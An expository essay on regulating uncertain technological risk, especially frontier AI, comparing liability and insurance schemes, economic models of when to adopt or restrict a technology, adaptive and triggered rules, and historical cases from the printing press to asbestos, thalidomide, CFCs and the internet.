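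Van der Merwe and colleagues cited the act as an example of a legislature changing the ordinary law of liability. Weil took them to be suggesting it as a model for AI and rejected it. He thinks a cap makes sense only if the main purpose of liability is to compensate victims. Regulators know how to make a nuclear plant safe, so they can require the precautions that the cap gives operators less reason to take, although he believes their rules have almost entirely stifled the industry. For advanced AI, he argues, no set of rules short of a worldwide ban on the most capable systems would guarantee safety, so developers and their insurers should bear the risk of the worst outcomes.

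### A model bill for catastrophic harm

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit group concerned with dangers from advanced technology, took up strict liability without the rest of Weil's scheme. In July 2026 it published a model bill for American states to adopt, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026). The bill declares frontier AI development abnormally dangerous and makes frontier developers strictly liable for any of the following:

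- at least 100 deaths
- substantial injury or illness to at least 500 people
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure
- more than $1 billion of property damage within 12 months

The deaths and injuries can come from a single event or accumulate over 12 months. The bill covers companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations (states may choose a different number) and that control a general-purpose model capable of such harm. A developer could not defend itself by showing that the AI acted unexpectedly. If several frontier developers contributed to a model, victims could recover the full amount from any of them. A company that published a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, would be liable for five years for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes from any version of it. Businesses that only use the technology would be exempt from the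 new liability, and developers could not shift the cost to them by contract.

The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), a summary of the bill, presents the bill as a powerful incentive to make models safe before release. The incentive is real for moderate disasters. If the $10 billion firm's AI system caused $5 billion of property damage, victims would no longer have to prove negligence with evidence held inside the company, and the firm could pay them.

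The bill would add little in the case of the $1 trillion catastrophe. The firm's expected payment of $10 million a year was already based on certain liability, and the bill does not require insurance or provide for punitive damages after near misses. Weil would want heavy damages in the clinical trial with a hundred injured participants, but that case would fall below every threshold in the bill, so the victims would have to rely on existing law.

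### Which schemes act before harm

A court could adopt strict liability for AI without a statute, as a New York court did for blasting in *Spano*, but developers might then learn the rule only after the first accident, so Weil wants legislatures to settle the rules early. Such a statute, like the Future of Life Institute's bill, would be in place before the harm, but courts would apply it mainly afterwards. The bill also lets a state's attorney general seek injunctions, though it does not specify what would justify one before a catastrophe.

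Compulsory insurance requires a statute and, as with mine blasting, is partly pre-emptive. Hanson's scheme, Weil's scheme and the Price-Anderson Act all include it. Weil calls his version "a bit of a hybrid". As he described it to AXRP, a regulator would estimate the worst harm a system could do and set the amount of cover, and an insurer would then decide whether to sell that cover at a price the developer could afford. The government would no longer make a yes-or-no licensing decision, but the regulator would still need a forecast. If it required more cover than any insurer would sell, it would ban the system for every developer without enough money of its own.

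A blogger who replied to Hanson in a post also called *Foom Liability* (2023) at first thought the idea amounted to a near-total ban. He later supported it, with compulsory insurance cover of $10 billion to $100 billion, as a modest improvement on a pause. He worried most about a laboratory too confident in its own safety, but thought the price of insuring a medium-sized accident might still influence it. If countries agreed to such a rule, he guessed, there was a 5 per cent chance that it would become a permanent ban and a 55 per cent chance that it would become a ban that clever start-ups could evade. He gave only a 10 per cent chance to the result he hoped for, in which insurers at first charge more than $10 billion for a policy, the laboratories spend a year or two on safety research, and the price falls to $3 billion.

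## Models of when to act while the risk is still being learned

Weil and Hanson would have juries or insurers price poorly understood dangers. If people will understand a danger better later, a government also has to decide how widely to allow the technology until then. Economists have modelled this decision and reached conflicting conclusions, mostly because they make different assumptions about where the new evidence comes from and how bad the harm could be.

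### A two-year example

Suppose a technology yields 10 a year and has a 0.1 probability of being dangerous. If it is dangerous, a year of full use costs 30. If everyone starts using it at once, they know by the end of the first year whether it is dangerous, and stop if it is:

First year: 10 − 0.1 × 30 = 7

Second year: 0.9 × 10 = 9

Total: 16

The government could instead keep the technology off the market for a year while researchers study it. If their research settles the question, society loses the first year's benefit but avoids the danger altogether. Waiting is therefore worth 9, which is less than the value of deploying at once.

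If the danger causes a loss of 300, deploying at once is worth 10 − 30 + 9 = −11. Waiting is still worth 9, so the government should wait.

Waiting pays only because the research produces evidence. If only use can reveal the danger, the government knows no more after a year's ban than it did before, and a ban for both years is worth 0. A trial at one-tenth scale might do better, because it yields 1 in the first year and causes a tenth of the harm:

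1 − 0.1 × 30 + 9 = 7

This assumes that a small trial limits the harm and reveals the danger as reliably as full use would. If a single release can cause the whole loss, as with an engineered virus, the trial is worth 1 − 30 + 9 = −20. The best policy has changed several times, although the probability of danger has stayed at 10 per cent.

### Evidence that arrives with time

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) models an economy in which each sector can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology's dangers become clearer over time. It may turn out to have harmful uses in many sectors, which the paper calls a "disaster", and some sectors that have already switched will then be unable to switch back. Schools, for example, might be unable to give up AI language models even after learning that the models harm students.

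Acemoglu and Lensman assume that people learn at the same rate however many sectors have switched. They also assume that the damage grows in proportion to the technology's capabilities. Each year without a disaster lowers the probability that one is coming:

p(t) = p₀e^(−λt) / (p₀e^(−λt) + 1 − p₀)

Here p₀ is the initial probability, t is the number of years that have passed without a disaster, and λ is the yearly rate at which a disaster would arrive if one were coming. In the paper's numerical example, p₀ is 20 per cent and λ is 0.05, so a disaster would take 20 years on average to arrive. The probability falls to 8.4 per cent after 20 years without a disaster and to 3.3 per cent after 40.

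A sector should switch to the new technology once the immediate gain exceeds the expected loss from being stuck with it after a disaster. The sectors with the least potential for damage therefore switch first, and the rest follow as the probability of disaster falls. If the old technology improves by 2 per cent a year, full adoption should take about 40 years when the new one improves by 2.6 per cent a year, and almost 60 years when it improves by 3.8 per cent.

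In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a better technology should take longer to spread, for two reasons. First, its potential damage grows faster. At their discount rate of 4 per cent a year, damage that grows by 2.6 per cent a year forever is equivalent to about 71 times the first year's damage, while damage that grows by 3.8 per cent is equivalent to 500 times. Second, delay sacrifices a smaller share of the benefit, because more of the benefit lies far in the future. The first ten years account for 13 per cent of the discounted value of output that grows by 2.6 per cent a year, but only 2 per cent if it grows by 3.8 per cent.

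The abstract of the published version, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), limits this result to damage that is large and proportional to the technology's productivity. The effect also takes time to appear. Their formula implies that the faster-improving technology should start to spread after about 9 years, the slower one should start after about 18, and the faster one falls behind the slower one only after about 22.

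The long delays depend partly on how the example is set up. The new technology is no better than the old one at first, so waiting initially sacrifices no benefits. In the slower case, nobody uses it for about 18 years, yet the probability of disaster falls from 20 to 9 per cent. Acemoglu and Lensman argue that people can gradually recognize many misuses before a technology is in full use. This is plausible for some dangers, but less so when nobody is using the technology at all.

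Without regulation, firms in the model adopt the technology too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. Sectors may also adopt it in the wrong order. AI that spreads disinformation, for example, could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for a social media company. A tax set separately for each sector would correct both problems, but the government would need very detailed information to set it. A simpler policy is to bar the most dangerous sectors from using the technology until a set date and leave the others free to choose.

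Acemoglu and Lensman leave out taxes collected after a disaster. They say including these taxes would not change the analysis much, and they doubt the taxes would be credible, because firms would already have abandoned the technology wherever they could.

### Evidence that comes only from use

Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, shows that conclusions about when to act depend heavily on the assumption that time alone brings evidence. In the main model of Gans (2024), *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, people learn about harms only from use. If a technology is dangerous, the chance of discovering this in a given year equals the share of the economy using it, so use by a tenth of the economy gives a one-in-ten chance.

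This makes the small trial in the two-year example much less attractive. If the harm would be 300, a year without harm at one-tenth scale lowers the probability of danger only from 10 to 9.1 per cent, still too high to justify full use. The trial loses 2 on average and cannot change the decision. A year without harm would justify full use only if the trial had covered at least 69 per cent of the economy. When people can stop using the technology, the best choice in Gans's model is therefore either full use at once or none.

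Full use can be the right choice even if its expected harm in the first year exceeds its expected benefit. If the government cannot learn more about the danger, it should allow the technology in the example only if the probability of danger is below 3.3 per cent. If a year of full use would show whether the technology is dangerous, the limit rises to 6.5 per cent, because the government can use that knowledge in the second year.

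Partial use can be best when adopters cannot stop using a technology. In Gans's model, if the danger costs 90 for each year of full use, the technology has an expected gain of 1 a year. A government that could learn nothing would allow it everywhere, but one that can learn should start with about 56 per cent of the economy and extend use if no harm appears. If the danger costs 110, the technology has an expected loss of 1 a year. A government that could learn nothing would then ban it, but one that can learn should start with 45 per cent.

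The table shows how learning changes first-year use, compared with use under a government that expects to learn nothing. An optimist here expects the technology to do more good than harm, and a pessimist expects the opposite.

| Source of evidence | Adopters can stop | Adopters cannot stop |
|---|---|---|
| Use | More use | Less use for an optimist, sometimes more for a pessimist |
| Research or time | No change | Less use for an optimist, no change for a pessimist |

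Gans therefore agrees with Acemoglu and Lensman that an optimist should hold back when adopters cannot stop using the technology. They disagree about what a pessimist gains by starting, which depends on whether people must use the technology to produce evidence.

The more realistic assumption depends on the danger. Gans notes that testing before release is common for medicines and buildings, but he thinks it works less well when a technology changes how people behave. A new social media algorithm might seem harmless in a short test but change behaviour widely once everyone uses it. Testers have a better chance of finding out before release whether an AI model can help someone make a weapon. A government could reasonably require tests for that danger while relying on experience to learn how AI affects schools.

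Gans also worries that the mere prospect of regulation could slow adoption, and cites Galasso and Luo's study of liability for medical implants.

### Liability compared with a ban

Gans (2024), in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, asks what a government should do after a warning. In his model, a fixed number of scientists choose which of two rival technologies to improve. He concludes that liability does at least as well as a tax on use, a tax does at least as well as a ban on use, and a ban on use does better than a ban on research.

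Suppose a technology is worth 10 to each user but has turned out to cause harm of 15. Scientists might improve it enough to be worth 20. A ban on use prevents the harm but leaves them no reason to try. A tax of 15 stops people from using the existing version but lets them use the improved one, for a net gain of 5. A ban on research alone is the worst policy, because people keep using the harmful version.

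Liability has an advantage over the tax when the rival technology's dangers are still uncertain. Suppose the rival provides a benefit of 10 and has a one-in-three chance of causing harm of 15, so its expected value is also 5. A government that taxes only proven harm leaves the rival untaxed. Users then value it at 10, and too many of them choose it. Under liability, users expect to pay for any harm that occurs. If they can pay in full, they value the rival correctly at 5. If they can pay no more than the 10 they gain from using it, they value it at about 6.7, which is still closer to 5 than their valuation under the tax.

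This ranking depends heavily on the size of the harm. Gans assumes that even a technology known to be harmful becomes worth using after enough improvement. His assumptions also mean that users can always pay for at least half the harm, whereas the $10 billion firm could pay for only 1 per cent of its $1 trillion catastrophe. He acknowledges that the case for a ban is stronger when the harm exceeds the benefits of even the improved technology.

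Gans calls the bans and taxes "ex ante" because they come before research and use in the second period. But in his main comparison, the government imposes them only on a technology already known to be harmful. The ranking therefore provides little evidence about whether liability is better than a restriction imposed before any harm has occurred.

### Growth against extinction

Acemoglu, Lensman and Gans measure harm as a loss of output, which is a poor way to value human extinction. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, values life separately and leaves out learning altogether. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, imagines an AI that raises consumption by 10 per cent for every year people run it, but also carries a fixed risk of extinction each year. People should keep running it as long as:

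δ × v < g

Here δ is the yearly risk of extinction, g is the growth rate, and v is the value of a year of life as a multiple of a year's consumption. Jones puts v at about 6 for the United States, where a year of life is typically valued at about $250,000 and consumption per person is about $40,000. At a risk of 1 per cent, the yearly loss equals 6 per cent of consumption, which is less than the 10 per cent gain. At 2 per cent, the loss equals 12 per cent of consumption, which exceeds the gain, so people should shut the AI down at once. The break-even risk is about 1.7 per cent. Jones says he made up the 1 and 2 per cent figures for illustration.

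Even if people should start running the AI, they should not necessarily run it for long. As they grow richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more. How quickly this happens depends on a number economists call γ, which measures how fast extra consumption loses its value. With a 1 per cent yearly risk, Jones finds:

| Value of γ | Years to run the AI | Final consumption, as a multiple of today's | Total risk of extinction |
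|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

When γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to people's well-being, so well-being can rise without limit. When γ is 2 or more, well-being has a ceiling, so even infinite consumption could not justify a large risk of extinction.

Jones finds an important exception if AI also produces medical advances that make people live longer. Those advances and the risk of extinction both affect how long people live, so the ceiling on the value of consumption does not apply, and large risks might be worth taking.

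He also expects poorer people to accept more risk than richer people because they gain more from extra consumption. This makes it harder to justify a single decision for the whole world, since a risk of extinction falls on everyone, including those who would refuse it.

A pause can help by producing evidence in Acemoglu and Lensman's model, but not in Jones's, where nothing reveals whether the AI is safe. An online post, *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, extends Jones's model to pauses. A correction in August 2025 reported an error in the original calculations and found that a pause was best in some cases. Better evidence about AI would narrow the disagreement over δ, but it would not determine which value of γ a government should use.

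### Preparing before the evidence arrives

If a dangerous technology does not exist yet, a government can prepare to regulate it without restricting anyone. Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a research institute, call their version of this strategy "radical optionality". In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) argue that governments should avoid overregulating AI for now but rapidly build the ability to regulate it well. They rely on four premises:

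- Within ten years, AI could bring about a change at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution.
- Nobody knows what such AI will be able to do or how best to govern it.
- Its importance for national security will make some government oversight unavoidable.
- Governments need years to build the capacity for that oversight.

The last premise is the reason not to simply wait. Suppose the technology in the two-year example will not be ready until the second year, and researchers will know by then whether it is dangerous. If the harm would be 300, a government that can act on their findings gets 9. A government that cannot act has to let the technology go ahead and gets 10 − 30 = −20, so being prepared is worth 29.

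Winter and Bullock want AI companies to report test results and security measures to the government, and to publish information that is less sensitive. Independent auditors would later check the companies' claims. Governments would also protect whistleblowers, test models themselves, help companies guard against theft, and hire more experts than they currently need. Most of this would require little of companies. Winter and Bullock estimate that a reporting rule proposed during the Biden administration, and later abandoned, would have required about five companies to each send one email every few months.

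Winter and Bullock would have governments spend almost without limit. They think a 5 per cent chance of improving such an important transition would justify a measure's cost, even with a 95 per cent chance that the measure would be useless. On the figures above, a 5 per cent chance of gaining 29 is worth 1.45, so a measure that cost 1 would be worth taking. But by the same reasoning, a small chance that a measure makes things worse also matters a great deal. Winter and Bullock warn against counterproductive measures, and for a programme of this size that risk matters more than the expense.

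They disagree with libertarians who favour permissionless innovation, the policy of allowing new technology by default and dealing with harms as they appear. They argue that hardly anyone would leave private ownership of nuclear weapons to the market, and that AI may become comparably important to the military. They also reject strict rules written in advance, because governments have a poor record of predicting technology. Their example is a 1992 American home-taping law, which personal computers soon made mostly obsolete.

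They apply the same approach to federal preemption, recommending that Congress wait until it knows which state AI laws cause problems. Congress passes few laws, so if it preempted state laws before deciding on a federal policy, it probably wouldn't replace them or undo the preemption soon.

### Rules that expire, adapt or wait for a trigger

A legislature that wants to restrict a technology now but expects to learn more can add a sunset clause, which makes the law expire on a set date unless the legislature renews it. Acemoglu and Lensman's proposal to bar dangerous sectors until a set date works much the same way.

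An expiry date makes most sense if evidence about the danger will arrive before it passes. If only use reveals the danger, a one-year ban in the two-year example expires with the probability of danger still at 10 per cent. Full use in the second year would then be worth −20 if the danger causes a loss of 300. A legislature could reduce this problem by funding research or exempting a trial from the ban. It would still have to decide whether the ban should lapse when members cannot agree on renewal, as under a sunset clause, even if the danger remains, or continue, as under a permanent law, even if the danger has proved imaginary.

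Adaptive regulation relies on repeated review instead of a single expiry date. *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (2026) recommends it as the default for new technologies, since regulators start with little information and the technologies keep changing. For extreme risks, the paper suggests using imagined scenarios to plan before the risks appear. Because people are likely to evade rules or campaign against them, it also recommends that regulators prepare to cope with harm as well as to prevent it.

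Reviews help only if they happen quickly enough and lead to action. *The Future-Proof Fantasy of AI Regulation* criticizes the European Union's AI Act on both counts. The act provides for yearly reviews of its lists of prohibited and high-risk uses, but for reviews of its governance system only every four years. If technology or its risks change, the European Commission "may" propose revisions but does not have to.

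A triggered rule removes some of that discretion. The legislature passes the rule in advance, but it takes effect only when a specified event occurs, such as an AI model reaching a dangerous score on a test. Companies bear the cost of complying only if the danger appears, and legislators do not have to write a law in an emergency.

The rule's value depends on the quality of the test. Suppose the technology in the example will again be ready in the second year and its danger costs 300. The government stops it if it fails a test that catches 80 per cent of dangerous technologies but also fails 10 per cent of safe ones:

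Safe and allowed: 0.9 × 0.9 × 10 = 8.1

Dangerous and allowed: 0.1 × 0.2 × (10 − 300) = −5.8

Total: 2.3

This is better than a ban, which is worth 0, and much better than unrestricted use, which is worth −20. But if the test catches only half of dangerous technologies, the total falls to −6.4 and a ban is better. The test has to catch about 72 per cent of them for the trigger to be better than a ban.

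A trigger can also become outdated. California's SB 1047, an AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Winter and Bullock point out that within months the Chinese company DeepSeek built a leading model on a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. They propose letting an agency update such definitions, which is faster than passing a new law but gives officials more discretion.

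### If no warning comes

All these policies work better if signs of a danger appear before it causes a catastrophe. Such signs may not appear, and the argument that humanity gets only one try is based on the assumption that they won't. In Gans's model, by contrast, people learn from harm in the first year and survive to use the lesson in the second.

Years without a disaster can also mislead people who misjudge how soon a danger would appear. In Acemoglu and Lensman's example, 40 such years reduce the probability of disaster from 20 to 3.3 per cent if a disaster would take 20 years to arrive on average, but only to 14 per cent if it would take 100.

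Winter and Bullock acknowledge that the need for state intervention could arise suddenly, which is partly why they want governments to prepare. Better testing might also reveal a danger before it hurts anyone. But a prepared agency still needs some evidence to act on. If neither research nor use provides it, the government must rely on its original estimate. In the two-year example, that means allowing the technology if the danger would cause a loss of 30 and banning it if the loss would be 300. Narayanan and Kapoor, who distrust such estimates for AI, would then see no sound basis for a ban.

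### If governments use the powers too readily

Governments may also act when they should not. Winter and Bullock consider the objection that regulators who are given new powers will find reasons to use them even where they aren't needed. They reply that elected politicians can supervise the regulators, and that deliberately weakening agencies is a short-sighted way to prevent overregulation. They add that most of their proposals let a government learn about AI without giving it control over anyone.

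This is a good defence of testing models and hiring experts. It is a weaker defence of the whole strategy, because knowledge alone would not stop a dangerous system. Someone must eventually be able to give an order, and Winter and Bullock also want agencies to have flexible legal authority.

The more harm a dangerous technology would do, the more misuse it takes to outweigh the benefit of a government's power to stop it. Suppose again that the technology will be ready in the second year, and that a government with this power always stops a dangerous technology but sometimes stops a safe one by mistake. If the harm is 30, unrestricted use is worth 7, and the power is worth having only if the government stops fewer than about 22 per cent of safe technologies. If the harm is 300, the power is worth having even if the government stops every technology.

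That calculation includes only mistakes about technology. Officials might also use their powers to entrench themselves or punish opponents. Because of this risk, Winter and Bullock leave broader emergency powers out of their proposals, although such powers could be vital in a sudden crisis. They cite a dispute between the US Department of War and the AI company Anthropic, in which the government appears to them to be abusing powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime emergencies to punish the company for its position in a contract negotiation. As a partial safeguard, they suggest that governments use only AI systems designed to refuse illegal orders.

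## What past technologies show

Governments have often used powers over new technology to protect themselves. In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson uses some of these cases to argue that legislators should leave new technology to the general law of injury, contract and crime. In his view, people repeatedly marvel at an invention, then fear it, then pass restrictive laws that do more harm than good. His main example is the printing press.

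### From the printing press to the comic book

The Catholic Church at first praised printing as a "divine art" because it helped spread the faith. It changed its mind after printers carried Martin Luther's Ninety-five Theses of 1517 across Europe. Church officials then required papal permission for new books and drew up the Index of Prohibited Books, a list of books Catholics were not allowed to read.

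The English Crown already punished seditious authors, sometimes by burning them at the stake. But by the time officials had traced a pamphlet to its printer, many copies might be in circulation. The Crown therefore licensed printers, had censors read books before publication, and used the court of Star Chamber to fine, imprison or mutilate offenders.

These laws did great damage, but panic probably doesn't explain them. Dickinson himself says that they protected the power of Church and Crown, and the rulers were right to think that printing threatened it. The example is better evidence that governments abuse pre-emptive powers than that people exaggerate the dangers of new technology. It also weakens the case for relying on punishment after the fact. The Crown turned to licensing because punishment came too late, and people now give the same reason for restricting engineered viruses. The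 reasoning was sound, even though the Crown used it mostly to prevent criticism of the king.

Dickinson's later examples show plenty of fear but less legislation. A Brooklyn newspaper warned in 1899 that magazines were spreading a "brain-rot contagion", and British critics around 1800 thought novels corrupted women, but he cites no law that followed from either complaint. In 1954 the psychiatrist Fredric Wertham blamed comic books for juvenile delinquency, and a Senate subcommittee held hearings. Congress never passed a law, but publishers adopted a strict code of their own because they feared federal regulation, and this changed American comics for decades.

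Most of these examples concern words and pictures. Six later technologies, most of which seemed able to injure people physically, provide a broader test:

| Technology | First serious warning | When the law acted | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asbestos | 1898 | British dust rules in 1931; mass litigation in the United States from the 1970s | Tens of thousands of deaths in Britain alone |
| Thalidomide | Nerve damage by 1960, birth defects in 1961 | US drug review, in place since 1938 | More than 10,000 injured children worldwide, 17 known in the United States |
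| Ozone-depleting chemicals | 1974 | US aerosol ban in 1978, treaty in 1987 | Some damage to the ozone layer, but far less than scientists had projected |
| Recombinant DNA | 1973–74 | US guidelines in 1976, relaxed from 1978 | No known outbreak |
| Genetically modified crops | Disputed | EU approval rules in 1990, no new approvals from 1998 to 2004 | No established harm to health; little cultivation in Europe |
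| Commercial internet | 1990s | US immunity from many lawsuits in 1996 | Rapid growth, and victims who could not sue the websites involved |

### Asbestos

Companies began mining asbestos commercially in 1878. By 1898, British factory inspectors considered its dust one of the most serious that workers breathed, according to *Hazards of unsettling the dust* (2001), a Times Higher Education review of a history of the industry. In 1906, French inspectors reported 16 deaths in the first five years of an asbestos textile factory. Thomas Legge, formerly Britain's chief medical inspector of factories, wrote in 1934 that opportunities to prevent the disease had been "badly missed" (quoted in Gee and Greenberg, *Asbestos*). Most of the deaths came later. Slavin (2006), in *Mineral Dusts are Dangerous*, reports an estimate that mesothelioma, a cancer that asbestos causes, will have killed about 90,000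 people in Britain between 1968 and 2050.

Britain regulated asbestos dust for most of the twentieth century, but these pre-emptive limits were far too weak. *The British approach to asbestos standard setting* (Greenberg, 2004) describes a series of ever lower limits. The early ones were supposed to prevent asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs, and the later ones to reduce asbestosis and cancer to "acceptable levels". Britain did not ban all asbestos until 1999. A ban in the 1930s would have given up a cheap fireproof material but saved a great many lives.

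In the United States, workers' compensation laws generally kept employees from suing their employers. Suits against asbestos manufacturers became common only after a federal appeals court upheld an insulation worker's award in 1973. The economist White calls the asbestos suits that followed the largest and most expensive personal injury litigation in American history. By the end of 2002, about 730,000 people had filed claims, and companies and insurers had spent more than $70 billion, according to RAND's *Asbestos Litigation Costs, Compensation, and Alternatives*. Claimants received 42 cents of each dollar, and the rest went to lawyers and other legal costs. The claimants' share comes to about $29 billion, or roughly $40,000 for each person who filed.

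Much of the cost fell on people who had made none of the decisions. The Los Angeles Times' *Asbestos Injury Payouts Reach $70 Billion* reports 66 companies in bankruptcy protection by the end of 2002, while White puts the number at 85, and nobody kept a master list. A study published by the Institute for Legal Reform (2003), a business group that campaigns against what it sees as excessive litigation, estimated that these bankruptcies eliminated 52,000 to 60,000 jobs and that the average affected worker lost about a quarter of their retirement account. The American Academy of Actuaries (2002) describes how, as the original manufacturers ran out of money, plaintiffs' lawyers turned to companies that had never made asbestos. Many defendants claimed that most of the people they paid were not ill.

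Clearer liability in the 1930s might have helped, but the diseases often take decades to appear. A manufacturer that discounts future costs at 5 per cent a year counts $1 million of damages due in 40 years as about $142,000 today. Its managers could also expect to retire before anyone sued. For a harm this slow, a strict dust limit or a ban would probably have worked better than even a well-designed liability rule.

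### Thalidomide and the ozone layer

The German company Grünenthal began selling thalidomide, a sedative, in 1957. It was available without a prescription in West Germany, and many pregnant women took it for morning sickness. In the United States, a company could not sell a new drug until it had given the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evidence of its safety. An American manufacturer applied to sell thalidomide in September 1960, and Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, repeatedly sent the application back as incomplete. She was still asking questions in November 1961, when doctors in Germany and Australia linked the drug to missing or shortened limbs in newborns.

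American families escaped most of the harm. Some were still affected because the law let the manufacturer give the drug to more than 1,000 doctors for "investigation" without FDA approval. Reactive law in Germany was slow. The criminal trial of Grünenthal's managers began in 1968 and ended in 1970 without a verdict, after the company had agreed to pay the victims 100 million marks. Prior review worked better here than lawsuits.

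But Kelsey did not foresee the birth defects. She first worried about nerve damage in adults, and her delay mattered because patients in other countries were taking the drug in the meantime. In the terms of Gans's model, the evidence came from use, in this case by Europeans. If every country had waited without better tests, they might only have discovered the danger later. Routine animal tests of the period might have missed it, since rats are much less sensitive to thalidomide than rabbits or people. Congress strengthened drug review in 1962, and economists have since tried to measure how many useful medicines the change delayed.

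Ozone protection is a better example of law that acted on a forecast. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in refrigerators and spray cans, would rise into the upper atmosphere and destroy ozone, which blocks ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978. British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. In 1987, before scientists had agreed on what caused the hole, governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required large cuts in CFCs. As the evidence improved, governments replaced the cuts with a complete phase-out.

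The Collaborative on Health and the Environment (2013), citing the United Nations Environment Programme, credits action since 1987 with preventing 20 million skin cancers and 130 million cataracts. These figures compare what happened with a projection, so nobody can check them directly. But lawsuits could hardly have prevented the same harm. A patient with skin cancer cannot show whose CFCs caused it, and CFCs stay in the atmosphere for decades, so waiting for cancers to appear before acting would have been too late. The CFC treaty had unusual advantages, however, because a few companies made most of the world's CFCs and were able to develop substitutes.

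### Recombinant DNA and genetically modified crops

Biologists learned in the early 1970s how to join DNA from different species and put it into bacteria. Some of them worried that a laboratory might accidentally create a new disease. In 1974 a group led by Paul Berg asked colleagues to postpone certain experiments, and in February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California to decide how the work could resume. They proposed stricter containment for riskier experiments, including the use of weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines based on these proposals in 1976. The guidelines bound only researchers who received NIH money, although most companies followed them voluntarily.

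No known outbreak followed, and from 1978 officials relaxed the guidelines as experience showed that most of the work was safer than people had feared. By 1982 Americans could buy human insulin made by bacteria. The restrictions probably prevented little harm, but their drawbacks were also small, mainly some delay to research. Waiting for harm might have produced the same result with less paperwork, but the scientists could not have known that in 1975, and lawsuits after an epidemic would have done little to repair the damage.

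This case counts against Dickinson's pattern. Fear led to rules, but officials loosened them as people learned more. They could do this easily because the rules were conditions on grants. Congress considered several bills on the subject but passed none. If it had passed one, loosening the rules would have required another vote.

Genetically modified crops are the closest of the six cases to an experiment, because two rich economies treated the same technology differently for decades. American regulators decided in 1986 to apply existing laws on food, pesticides and plant pests to the crops. American farmers began planting them widely in 1996, and modified varieties now cover more than 90 per cent of the country's maize and soybean fields. The European Union required special approval from 1990 and approved no new crops between 1998 and 2004, and European farmers still grow very few.

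If modified food were making people ill on a large scale, Americans' health would probably have suffered more than Europeans'. A 2016 review by the US National Academies of Sciences found no sign of this, although it reported that herbicide-resistant weeds had become a serious problem for farmers. The comparison is imperfect because Europeans eat meat from animals fed on imported modified soybeans, many European shoppers would have refused the crops anyway, and a small effect on health could go unnoticed. In 2013 the Nature Institute, whose website is critical of the crops, listed them among technologies for which there were early warnings and time to intervene.

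American courts also handled one kind of damage, financial loss, reasonably well. In 2006 traces of an experimental rice owned by the German company Bayer turned up in the ordinary American crop, and foreign buyers stopped purchasing it. Bayer agreed in 2011 to pay farmers up to $750 million. The farmers could trace their losses to one company, and it could pay. On the evidence so far, the lighter American rules did better than Europe's, and Dickinson could fairly cite the European restrictions as an example of fear producing a bad law.

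### The commercial internet

Supporters of permissionless innovation often point to the internet. Dickinson quotes a member of the US Federal Trade Commission who credited the internet's benefits to entrepreneurs' freedom to experiment. But Congress limited reactive law as well as pre-emptive law. In 1995 a New York court ruled that the online service Prodigy could be liable for a user's defamatory message, partly because it moderated its message boards. Congress responded the next year with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which prevents courts from treating a website as the publisher of what its users post.

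In 1995 someone used America Online to advertise T-shirts that mocked the victims of the Oklahoma City bombing, and gave Kenneth Zeran's telephone number. Zeran received death threats and complained to the company repeatedly. In 1997 a federal appeals court held that he could not sue the company for leaving the advertisements up or for failing to block new ones. He could have sued the person who posted them, but nobody ever identified that person.

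The early internet provides little evidence about a policy of letting a technology spread and then making those who cause harm pay, because those who caused many of the harms never had to pay. Section 230 very likely helped the growth of websites that depend on users' posts, but nobody can say how much they would have grown without full immunity.

Copyright law suggests an alternative. Under a 1998 statute, a website is protected from damages for its users' copyright infringement only if it removes the material after a proper complaint. Video sites and social networks grew enormously under that rule. A similar duty for threats and defamation might have helped Zeran without stopping the industry's growth, though websites would probably have removed some lawful posts to avoid liability.

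Dickinson's pattern does fit another part of the same act. Alarm about online pornography led Congress to make it a crime to send "indecent" material to minors over the internet. The Supreme Court struck those provisions down in 1997 because they restricted too much lawful speech between adults, while Section 230 remained in force.

### Counting false alarms

Critics of precaution believe that Europe's treatment of genetically modified crops is typical and that governments often restrict things that turn out to be safe. The European Environment Agency, an EU body, tried to test this claim. Its first report on the subject, in 2001, contained 14 case studies, including asbestos, all of dangers that governments had been slow to address. *Twelve late lessons*, the report's closing chapter, says the editors asked each contributor when the first credible scientific warning came and what regulators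 then did about it. The editors also looked for precautions that had proved unnecessary. They found no example strong enough to include, as edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows* reported, though they thought the "millennium bug" might be worth studying later.

A second report, the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), returned to the question. Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, gathered 88 cases that earlier writers had presented as false alarms. They accepted a case only if regulators had acted against a suspected risk and later science gave at least "high confidence" (67 per cent or more) that the risk did not exist. Their list divides as follows:

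| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Damage to the ozone layer |
| Scientists had not settled the question | 32 | Genetically modified organisms |
| Regulators never acted | 11 | Coffee and pancreatic cancer |
| Critics had considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk would have increased another | 6 | Nitrites in meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

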